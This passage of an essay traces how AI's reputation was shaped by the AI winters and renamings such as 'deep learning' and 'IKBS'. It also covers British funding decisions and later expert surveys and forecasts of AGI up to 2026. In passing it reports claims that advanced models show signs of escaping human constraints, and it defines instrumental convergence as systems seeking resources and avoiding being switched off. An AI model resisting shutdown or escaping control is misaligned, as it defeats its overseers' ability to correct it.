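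This comes close to measuring the effect of a name directly, but it is only a correlation. The papers on neural networks may have been worse on average, and support vector machines did perform better on many of the small datasets of the time. The evidence also concerns the name "neural networks" rather than "artificial intelligence". The reviewers were machine learning specialists who had moved on to a newer method, and many of them were too young to have been disappointed by expert systems, let alone the perceptron.

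The later name "deep learning" described a real feature of the new networks, their many layers, and let their designers avoid a term that reviewers disliked. The disrepute faded soon after the networks began to produce good results. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech, and within months they had matched a system that the company had been improving for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

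### The retreat from human-level AI

AI's bad reputation may have affected what researchers were willing to attempt as well as what they called their work. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." He thought researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems.

The journal received Brooks's paper in September 1987, when the collapse had barely begun, although people often read this remark as a description of the second winter. Brooks attributed the retreat to researchers' growing appreciation of how hard the original goal was. He was also promoting a rival programme to build simple robots that behaved sensibly in the real world, as insects do, and it helped his case to portray everyone else as having lost their nerve. His remark is good evidence that the ambition had faded by the late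 1980s, but it does little to show that the winter was responsible.

"AI" had come to mean work on the subproblems, so researchers who still wanted to build machines with general abilities eventually needed another name for their goal. In the early 2000s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of essays on such machines. His former colleague Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but few people had noticed. The book appeared in 2007, and the first full conference on AGI took place in 2008.

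The other new names, such as "business logic", were meant to sound less ambitious than AI, but Goertzel and Legg wanted theirs to sound more ambitious. They kept both words of "artificial intelligence", which suggests that they weren't worried about the term's associations.

AGI at first met with a good deal of amusement. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) retells a story from Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Norvig had extended a company planning spreadsheet so that he could enter "Human-level intelligence" for the year 2030. Within an hour, a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. Goertzel wondered whether choosing a date 23 years away was a way of calling the goal "Somebody else's problem". Even so, the 2030 date implies that Norvig did not think human-level AI was impossible.

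Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, with AGI as its stated aim. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s had put people on the lunatic fringe, and that even in 2010 the founders got a lot of eye-rolling at conferences.

Legg's memory is open to the same doubts as Hinton's, and the eye-rolling didn't stop DeepMind from raising money or hiring able researchers. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. But Legg describes a kind of disbelief that the business stories leave out. By 2010 it was respectable to work on speech or vision, under one name or another, but much less so to say that the work might lead to a machine as capable as a person.

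### Fear of looking foolish

People may scoff at a bold claim even if they don't remember past failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, suggested in a 2017 essay that fear of looking foolish keeps researchers from saying AGI might be near. The essay's main evidence is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané.

Darley and Latané asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent did. When all three people were real participants, someone reported the smoke in only three groups out of eight, or 38 percent. In the other five, nobody did, even when it made them cough. If each person had acted as they would alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about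 98 percent of groups.

According to Yudkowsky, each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees a room full of calm people. He argued that a fire alarm helps because everyone learns at the same time that leaving is socially acceptable, even though the alarm may be weaker evidence of fire than the smoke. He also argued that AGI would never have such an alarm, that every advance would be open to argument, and that researchers would keep saying "decades away" until very late.

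Yudkowsky pointed to aviation and nuclear physics to show that experts can be wrong about inventions that are only a few years away. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Nuclear fission was discovered only in December 1938, so Fermi's doubt can't have come from anything like an AI winter. But neither his example nor Wright's shows much about whether embarrassment keeps experts quiet. Wright was talking privately to the one person who shared his hopes, and Fermi was estimating the odds of something nobody had done. Both seem to have been honestly mistaken, so their examples are better evidence that forecasting is hard.

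Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky at length. Grace (2021) tentatively accepted that people show less caution than they should because they fear looking afraid, but doubted that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. She noted that in a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She also noted that Darley and Latané preferred a slightly different explanation, that people see others relaxed and sincerely conclude there is no danger.

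AI researchers who privately doubt the consensus but are embarrassed to say so might admit it in an anonymous questionnaire, whereas those who have been reassured by calm colleagues would have no doubts to report.

Grace describes a gradual alternative, in which evidence accumulates and a few people risk ridicule by speaking early, each making it less embarrassing for the next. Concern about damage to the ozone layer and about experiments with recombinant DNA grew this way, without a single event that convinced everyone. Having something impersonal to point to also helps. Saying "have you seen GPT-3 though?" is easier than confessing that AI seems frightening, because it doesn't depend on trusting the speaker's judgement. Similarly, the 2008 blogger felt free to write "AI" again because a respected website had already done so.

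Fear of looking foolish can therefore explain disbelief without the winters, but the winters may still matter, because a record of failed predictions may well influence which opinions look foolish. Yudkowsky's own essay lists "historical bad feelings about AI winters" among the social barriers to saying that AGI is close. Comparing age groups could help separate the two explanations, because ordinary embarrassment should affect young researchers as much as those who remember the winters. It should also weaken in private.

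## What officials wrote and did after the two downturns

Officials who fund research can fear looking foolish as much as researchers do, and they seldom know enough to settle a technical dispute themselves. Britain is the best-documented case of how officials treated AI after it disappointed them, because several people who worked in or near its government later wrote about what happened.

### How a reputation spread

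In 1990 Martin Lam, a former civil servant, checked the Lighthill report against what had happened since. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, he compares his time on a Research Requirements Board, a government committee that considered research proposals, with his jury service during the same period. He describes both groups as mature people with honest intentions, none of whom volunteered a view at first. The jurors were grateful to anyone who said something definite, such as "That policeman was a liar", because it helped the others reach a conclusion. On the board, too, one member's opinion grew sharper as the others took it up, and it then became the basis of the collective judgement.

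Lam used this comparison to explain why the Lighthill report had an effect "far more potent" than its text justified, particularly on the great majority of people who never read it. Lighthill had supported automation and computer studies of the brain, but his report had a reputation for opposing AI in general. Lam thought this reputation was enough to turn undecided committees against the field, and that they would otherwise have kept making somewhat random decisions.

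This is stigma in the strict sense, since committee members who hadn't read the report were judging work by its name. But Lam gives little evidence. He cites no proposal that a board rejected because of Lighthill and doesn't say whether his own board ever discussed AI. The mechanism he describes could also help a field. If a committee seizes on the first strong opinion it hears, an enthusiast can sway it as easily as a critic.

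### The review of 1982

Lam wrote that the report cast "something of a shadow" over AI during the 1970s, and that the field came back in the early 1980s mainly because of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Papers from the autumn of 1982 show opinion changing. In October, Roger Needham and the Cambridge mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a review, *Artificial Intelligence research in the UK*. Agar notes that they recommended a "significant upgrading" of the staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

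Nine years after the Lighthill report appeared, Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer asked for more money for the laboratory it had hurt most. Both men knew the case against AI at first hand. Needham was an unlikely person to recommend more funding, because in 1973 he had basically agreed with Lighthill and had wanted people to forget the name "artificial intelligence" as soon as possible. Swinnerton-Dyer was among the people whose work or comments Lighthill had acknowledged.

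John Kingman, who chaired the research council, wrote to Lighthill that month, and Lighthill replied in November. He took credit for the improvement at Edinburgh and still objected to mixing AI with biology. He complained about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences", which were prospering, at the expense of British industry, which was not. In 1986 he told the newsletter *Machine Intelligence News* that AI had developed "very much as I forecast".

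Lighthill's letter shows that he needed to concede little, because he had always approved of AI work with a practical purpose and the government was about to pay for such work.

### Alvey and its substitute for "AI"

The Alvey programme began in 1983 and was named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who led the inquiry that proposed it. Angelica Agredo Montealegre, then a doctoral student at King's College London, wrote a historical appendix to *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. She puts the programme's total cost at £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. The programme supported more than 300 projects, nearly 200 of them collaborations between companies and universities.

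Alvey also funded software engineering, microchips and the design of interfaces between people and machines, so far less than the full £350 million went to AI. Still, Alvey was Britain's first large national programme to include AI.

Luke Georghiou, who helped to evaluate Alvey from 1983 to 1990, describes it as a response to Japan. He thinks it remarkable that Margaret Thatcher's government agreed to intervene in industry on this scale, and repeats a story that Arnold Weinstock, head of the electronics company GEC, persuaded her against her instincts. The programme's supporters won back funding a decade after Lighthill's report by showing that British firms might fall behind, without having to prove that he had been wrong about AI.

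Partly because of the stigma, Alvey's planners named the AI part "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" (IKBS), which Georghiou calls a "deliberately coined synonym for AI". By his account, a group of leading AI academics, whom Alvey's director Brian Oakley nicknamed the "artificial intelligentsia", was ready by 1981 to rehabilitate the subject. They wanted to escape the stigma of Lighthill's review and avoid the looser label "expert systems".

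Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, agrees about the motive but blames different people. He says Alvey's officials, and academic advisers from outside AI, launched the programme in "scrupulous avoidance" of the term "artificial intelligence". His account implies that the people handing out the money shared the prejudice, whereas Georghiou's implies that AI researchers were protecting themselves against a prejudice they expected and may have overestimated. Agredo Montealegre also attributes the replacement term to AI researchers. Michie's version deserves some caution because he had been fighting British officials for almost twenty years, but two witnesses with such different positions are unlikely to have invented the same motive.

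The term "artificial intelligence" was acceptable in some parts of the British government. Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer put it in the title of their review. Agredo Montealegre cites a 1986 file in which the Medical Research Council's "Artificial Intelligence Advisory Group" considered grant applications. Some of the applicants had described their expert systems as AI, apparently without fearing that this would hurt their chances.

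### What the name may have cost

Michie believed that the new name also changed what Alvey could support. Researchers could justify work on planning and search by its connection with operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics, and they could justify logic programming without appealing to AI. Machine learning was harder to justify, he wrote, because its supporters had to rely on the link between computing and psychology that Lighthill had discredited.

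His main example was how to get knowledge into an expert system. Most builders interviewed specialists, but psychologists already knew that people often lose the ability to describe a skill as they master it. Skilled typists can type the alphabet in a few seconds but need several minutes to label a blank diagram of a keyboard, and they often get some letters wrong.

Michie preferred rule induction, in which a program works out rules from records of what an expert decided. Suppose a bank has files on 1,000 loan applications. The program looks for the question that best separates the approvals from the refusals, perhaps whether the applicant has a job. It then divides the files by the answer and repeats the search within each group. The path from the first question to a final group gives a rule that the banker may never have put into words. Michie said that the company Brainware had used this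 approach to build the largest expert system at the time, with more than 30,000 rules, and that nobody could feasibly have built it by interviewing experts.

If officials neglected machine learning because of Lighthill, the stigma did real damage, since most AI now depends on learning from data. But Michie names no learning project that Alvey turned down. He also concedes that the interview method had disappointed government sponsors in Japan and other countries, where Lighthill had no authority. American companies had used the method throughout the boom. Engineers in Tokyo and California who ignored psychology must have had reasons unrelated to Lighthill, and British engineers may have shared them.

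### Why Alvey ended

Evaluators judged Alvey's AI work differently depending on what they measured. Erik Arnold, a consultant, reviewed the IKBS programme for the government. According to a summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, he concluded that it had been a big success in reviving British AI, which had started with very few scientists and probably only one university department able to do the work. The final evaluation of the whole Alvey programme, published in 1991, rated IKBS below the other areas and concluded that Alvey had failed to make British computing more competitive. The directors had expected the industry's trade deficit to reach £1 billion by 1990, but it passed that figure in 1984.

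The government had already refused a successor to the Alvey programme in 1988 and put its effort into ESPRIT, the European programme. Agredo Montealegre attributes part of the disappointment to a misunderstanding about how long Alvey would last. Its managers assumed from early on that the work would continue, and some of their plans made sense only over ten years, but ministers and companies thought they had agreed to a single five-year programme.

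Thatcher's ministers also disliked helping firms with anything close to a finished product, so they restricted Alvey to "pre-competitive" research, work on general technologies that companies would later develop separately. Few of the companies were willing or able to do that. Researchers also had to use British computers, and Georghiou recalls someone comparing one of these and its American rival to a Trabant and a Ferrari. Oakley later called the bulk purchase of British machines "an expensive mistake".

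Nobody compared the AI cuts of the 1970s with the treatment of other research that had the same sponsors but had promised less. A rough comparison is possible for the Alvey programme, which also funded software engineering and microchips. Those fields lost the programme too when the government declined to renew it. Disappointment with AI may have contributed to that decision, but ministers had enough other reasons to make it.

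British officials were also recommending a branch of AI to industry in the middle of the second winter. In 1993 the Department of Trade and Industry started a programme to interest companies in neural networks, under the name "neural computing". Its budget was £5.75 million over six years, or less than £1 million a year, while Alvey had received about £40 million a year of public money for all its subjects. According to an evaluation, after eighteen months 3,500 of the participating companies could name a use for neural networks in their business and 1,000 had taken some action. The companies did not go on to invest without a subsidy.

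### "Jam tomorrow"

Lam concluded in 1990 that Lighthill had probably got more things right than wrong. He agreed that robots still could not see in any general sense, and he pointed out that no system for recognising continuous speech was yet on the market.

He thought Lighthill had been too pessimistic about machine translation. The European Commission was using a program called Systran, whose output made sense but needed editing. It had once translated "satellite channel" for Lam as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English Channel. Lighthill had also underestimated how much human knowledge could reduce a program's search, and had not foreseen that computer scientists would take up neural networks again.

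Lam complained that there was still too much "jam tomorrow" about AI, a phrase from Lewis Carroll for a treat that never arrives. He noted that the official reviewer of Alvey's AI work had counted 150 to 200 additional academic staff as a gain. Lam called this "an accumulation of means rather than an achievement of end products". He asked how long people would have to suspend disbelief.

Lam, a former official, cited earlier disappointments as a reason for doubt, both those that Lighthill had described and those of the Fifth Generation project. But he also reviewed the field subject by subject and found that Lighthill had been too pessimistic about some of it. He admitted that AI might simply need time, as lasers and superconductivity had.

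Lam's mistakes came mostly from judging AI by its products, which come years after the research that makes them possible. An official who uses that test will learn about progress late, even without any prejudice against the field. Carnegie Mellon's system had recognised 1,000 words of continuous speech in 1987. Lam knew of prototypes that reportedly had vocabularies of 2,000 words and found it amazing that they worked so well, but he still felt that practical use was far away. He also wrote that few people would now support the extreme view that AI was "destined to surpass human capability".

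Michie's reply on this point was mostly scornful. He wrote that Lam was repeating Lighthill's error of classifying a field from a distance, and compared the result to grouping bats with birds because both are warm-blooded and fly. He ended with the story of a British defence committee under Lord Esher, which in 1912 sifted documents, cross-examined experts and decided to abandon aeroplanes in favour of balloons. Esher told the Cabinet the following year that this had been a serious mistake. The story weakens Michie's own case for better procedures. He had long complained that Lighthill worked too quickly and consulted too few people, but Esher's committee was thorough and just as wrong.

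### McCarthy's answer to officials

In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) objected that Lam, like Lighthill, had left out the science. His example was nonmonotonic reasoning, which researchers had learned to express in mathematical logic over the previous fifteen years or so. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion, but people who are told that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety can fly, then withdraw that conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. A machine with common sense would have to do the same. McCarthy compared leaving this work out of a survey of AI to leaving quarks out of a survey of physics because engineers can build reactors without them.

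McCarthy also described an exchange with Lighthill from their televised debate about the Lighthill report. McCarthy had argued that a subject could be worth pursuing without quick results, noting that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, a leading authority on fluid flow, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was "completely floored", and regretted that the BBC had cut the exchange, because it would have let viewers judge how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. He added that other researchers had made considerable advances on turbulence by 1990.

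McCarthy forecast that machines would match people in every domain in "between 5 years and 500 years", counting from 1990. He gave a wide range because he thought some fundamental problems had not yet been identified, so nobody could say how long they would take to solve. In logic, for example, 150 years passed between Leibniz and Boole, and another 40 before Frege, although each advance seemed obvious afterwards.

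A budget official could do little with this estimate. It did not support promises of results within a five-year programme. But officials could not use it to dismiss human-level AI as a problem for later centuries either, because McCarthy, who had been through both downturns, still took seriously the possibility of reaching it within five years.

He criticized the officials' planning more than their doubts. The Japanese had set goals for 1992 that depended on new ideas, and he said more money could not guarantee that those ideas would come on schedule. In the United States, he blamed the Mansfield Amendment for pushing researchers towards short projects. He wrote that one major institution's earlier work was still famous, while its work afterwards had "sunk without a trace". He did not name the institution, so his comparison is hard to check. If he was right, sponsors who reacted to broken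 promises by demanding quick products made another disappointment more likely.

As for the Lighthill report, McCarthy doubted that it had done much harm except to Britain's competitive position.

### What later official reports made of the past

By 2016 neural networks were recognising images and speech well, and governments were again writing reports about AI. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, or AGI. It said that attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had "made little headway over many decades of research" (reprinted in Robotics Law Journal, 2016). It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence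 in newly released report* (Conditt, 2016) summarised that consensus as general AI being "decades away".

The council did use the past as a reason to doubt AGI, but it pointed to a lack of technical progress, and that argument would have been just as strong if no sponsor had ever cut a budget. Despite this doubt about AGI, the administration called for long-term investment in AI research in the same month.

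In 2018 the House of Lords committee discussed the winters directly, describing AI as a field of "boom and bust cycles" in which researchers had been unable to deliver on all their promises soon enough. It therefore concluded that the current excitement was unlikely to last indefinitely and that "a note of caution" would be wise. It did not recommend spending less, and it expected interest and investment to continue this time because companies were already selling products that used AI.

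Several witnesses told the committee that excessive hype had damaged the credibility of AI and its researchers in the past, and that researchers were in danger of repeating the mistake. The committee was more careful about the history than many textbooks, noting that it was unclear whether the Lighthill report had reduced funding at all, and that American support had followed a similar course independently.

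The committee wrote that there had been "little to no progress" on AGI, citing evidence from Michael Wooldridge, the AI researcher who had struggled to recruit machine learning specialists for a conference in 2011. Some witnesses also complained that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more immediate problems. So the committee's disbelief came from experts describing the present, and it did not cite the winters at this point.

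The committee had also heard the opposite view in person when members visited DeepMind in September 2017 and learned that the company wanted to build the first general-purpose learning machine. They watched a program teach itself the arcade game Breakout over hundreds of games until it could win faster than a human player. According to the committee's notes, nobody could fully comprehend the capabilities of the systems people might create. Three months before the visit, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The committee's judgement therefore looks badly timed, although many AI researchers would have agreed with it.

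In her appendix, Agredo Montealegre drew stronger conclusions from the past than the committee did. She called Lighthill's assessments "arguably prescient", because nobody had built a general-purpose system in the twentieth century and many researchers still thought the goal unfeasible. But her practical advice to governments was administrative: agree clear goals with everyone involved, evaluate programmes years after they end, and listen to experts from outside the field. She also warned that the idea of "AI winters" in Britain obscured these lessons, because it drew attention to the mood rather than to how officials had designed the programmes.

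In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) opens by stating that "no comfortable historical reference captures the impact" of AI on national security, and rejects comparisons with stealth bombers and the race to the moon. Congress had created the commission through a defence bill in 2018. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commissioners urged the government to spend billions of dollars or risk falling behind China, and quoted their statement that "we must win the AI competition".

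Edward Feigenbaum had made much the same argument for American spending in the 1980s, with Japan as the rival. He had a financial interest in expert systems, and several members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had one in the new AI boom. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle. This doesn't make the commission's assessment wrong, but rivalry with China and the technology industry's views are enough to explain its urgency, without reference to the history of AI funding.

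### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The White House called its AI strategy of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, so rivalry was still the official theme. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). The word dismisses those fears as a deliberate deception, but it could be used by someone who thinks AI is overrated or by someone who thinks it is powerful but safe.

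Trump's next move fits the belief that AI is powerful. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). The two statements were only three weeks apart, and the AI winters were equally far in the past on both dates, so memory of the winters cannot explain the change. It could in principle have influenced Trump's initial position.

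Trump later gave more of the reasoning. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026). In these remarks he gave competition with China and a general dislike of regulation as reasons, and did not say that AI had failed before and would probably fail again.

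The administration had been acting on claims about AI's abilities since the summer. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in its title.

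Officials who thought the companies were exaggerating would have had little reason to take a product off the market. The weak written rules are therefore poor evidence that officials disbelieved the companies. The rules could equally reflect a wish to keep American companies ahead, or a preference for informal pressure over law. It is hard to say which mattered most, because by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

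Chinese officials also wanted their country to lead in AI, but *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, used very different language about the danger. In November 2026 it published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

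The *Qiushi* essay has no legal force and may be partly meant for foreign readers. But China's economic planning agency had promised on November 3 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Rivalry alone cannot explain why Trump's views on regulation and extinction differed so much from those in *Qiushi*, since each country saw the other as its main competitor. Different attitudes to state control of industry are a more obvious possible explanation.

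## Surveys, expert panels and forecasts of advanced AI

Officials who called AGI distant usually relied on AI researchers, so it matters whether the winters kept researchers' expectations low. The panels and surveys held since 2008 provide only partial evidence, because none was designed to test this.

### The Asilomar panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, appointed a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Barbara Grosz, who had worked on speech understanding in the 1970s, and Andrew Ng, who was still at school when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. After several months of email and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA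 in 1975.

One subgroup considered whether AI might set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the participants were sceptical of this idea and of any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were, but some panellists wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly and work out how likely it was.

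The chairs' report does not mention the AI winters. Its closest remark is that AI scientists openly called progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace", given earlier hopes. That judgement about results was reasonable at a time when no program could reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, which Selman attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. The change therefore came within a couple of years of the 2012 image recognition result, among a group that included many people who had been through the second winter.

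Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel also led to a permanent project at Stanford. A group chaired by Peter Stone, who had been at Asilomar, released the study's first report in September 2016. The group considered what AI might do in a typical North American city by 2030 and found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

Some experts worried in 2016 that the excitement would end in another winter. Michael Littman, a co-author of the study's second report, recalled that the hype that year was "as high as it's ever been, if not higher", according to Fortune's *A.I. keeps on trucking despite threats of a long and cold winter* (2021). Here the memory of past busts clearly did affect researchers, but it made them fear a loss of investment.

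### The surveys of 2016 to 2023

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and several universities surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, collecting individual forecasts that show differences a panel's report would hide. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, making it fully automatable. The table gives the year by which each outcome reached a 50 percent chance in the combined forecasts.

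| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 15 and 21 percent of the invited researchers took part in the surveys. The forecast date for "every task" barely changed in the six years to the summer of 2022, then moved 13 years earlier by October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but respondents from the added conferences had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

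The difference between the last two columns is much larger than the change over time. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet in 2023, asking about occupations produced a date 69 years later than asking about tasks. Even more oddly, respondents in the 2016 survey who were asked about particular jobs thought it would take almost 90 years to automate the work of an AI researcher, about twice as long as others gave for automating every task.

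People seem to think about technology when asked about "every task" and about actual jobs when asked about "every occupation". Whatever the reason, a change of wording can move the answer by several decades, so the answers are not precise measurements of belief. A ten-year difference between older and younger researchers would be easy to miss or to produce by accident.

### What AAAI members doubted in 2025

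The most widely quoted sceptical result comes from a survey that the AAAI ran for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The survey had 475 respondents. 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America.

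This judgement is about a method, so someone could hold it and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within ten years. Yann LeCun took this kind of position in early 2025, when he said that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, would not reach human level just by getting bigger. Respondents did not generally think existing techniques were useless either. In the same survey, 61.8 percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half symbolic AI. Anyone who believes this will naturally doubt that larger neural networks are enough, whether or not they remember the 1980s.

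The AAAI report contains the clearest collective statement that the winters mattered. Its chapter on ethics and safety says that over-promising caused several "winters", after which other computer scientists were often sceptical of the field. It adds that the AI community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and left the subject to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Seven of the report's 25 panel members had also been on the Asilomar panel, so they knew this history first-hand.

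Their account explains researchers' reluctance to speculate better than it explains their disbelief. At Asilomar the researchers did speculate on the record, and they concluded that the radical outcomes were unlikely. According to the chapter, as late as 2020 most AI researchers "would have laughed" at the idea of guiding an AI system by telling it in English to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. That reaction seems reasonable, since nothing that worked remotely like this had existed for most of their careers.

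AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter on hype chaired by Rodney Brooks, who had noticed the retreat from human-level AI in the 1980s, cites the winters as what happens when hype bubbles burst. It reports that 79 percent of respondents did not think current perceptions of AI matched reality. Only 36 percent of the sample, or about 170 people, chose to answer the questions on this topic, and the questions did not ask in which direction perceptions were wrong. The chapter interprets the answers as a complaint about exaggeration. Most respondents probably meant that, but a researcher who thought the public was underestimating AI would have given the same answer.

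Researchers' jobs could also explain part of the disagreement. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and power. Academics have the opposite incentive, because professors whose work depends on the need for new ideas have little to gain from saying that more computing power will be enough.

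Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers an explanation that does not involve the winters. The survey of 111 AI experts found that those least worried about catastrophe also tended to be the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Stigma might have caused this unfamiliarity by leading researchers to avoid the subject, but the survey cannot show this.

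Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about AGI mainly because they view history differently. For example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology improves quickly and then levels off, but believes that another always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. A sceptic can look at the same history and focus on the levelling off. The winters most plausibly influence opinion through these differing views of history. A researcher who saw expert systems stall might expect the next method to stall too, while Kurzweil would regard the same episode as the gap before neural networks took over. However, Fisher and Severini analyse arguments and do not test how anyone came to hold a particular view.

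### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most forecasts in the early rounds fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, solved one of these problems about a year later.

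The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and published their answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive in 2039 or earlier.

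Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely. They are also predictions of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it arrives. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had earlier objected to how it presented another question that asked panellists to predict what others would conclude, and the institute revised the report.

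Differences between the groups are better evidence of the winters' influence than the forecast dates themselves. Asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Most superforecasters have never worked in AI, so a winter could not have damaged their careers, yet their forecast was only slightly earlier than the experts'. If the experts did inherit a special disbelief from the winters, it was too weak to make them more sceptical than the public. It could still be making some older experts more sceptical, since the published medians combine all ages.

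The panel's views also changed slowly. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered again nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much, but it had started lower, so the difference may not mean that experts are more stubborn.

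In August 2026, Anthropic compared what 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults expected of AI (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026, a Korean summary of the study). Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

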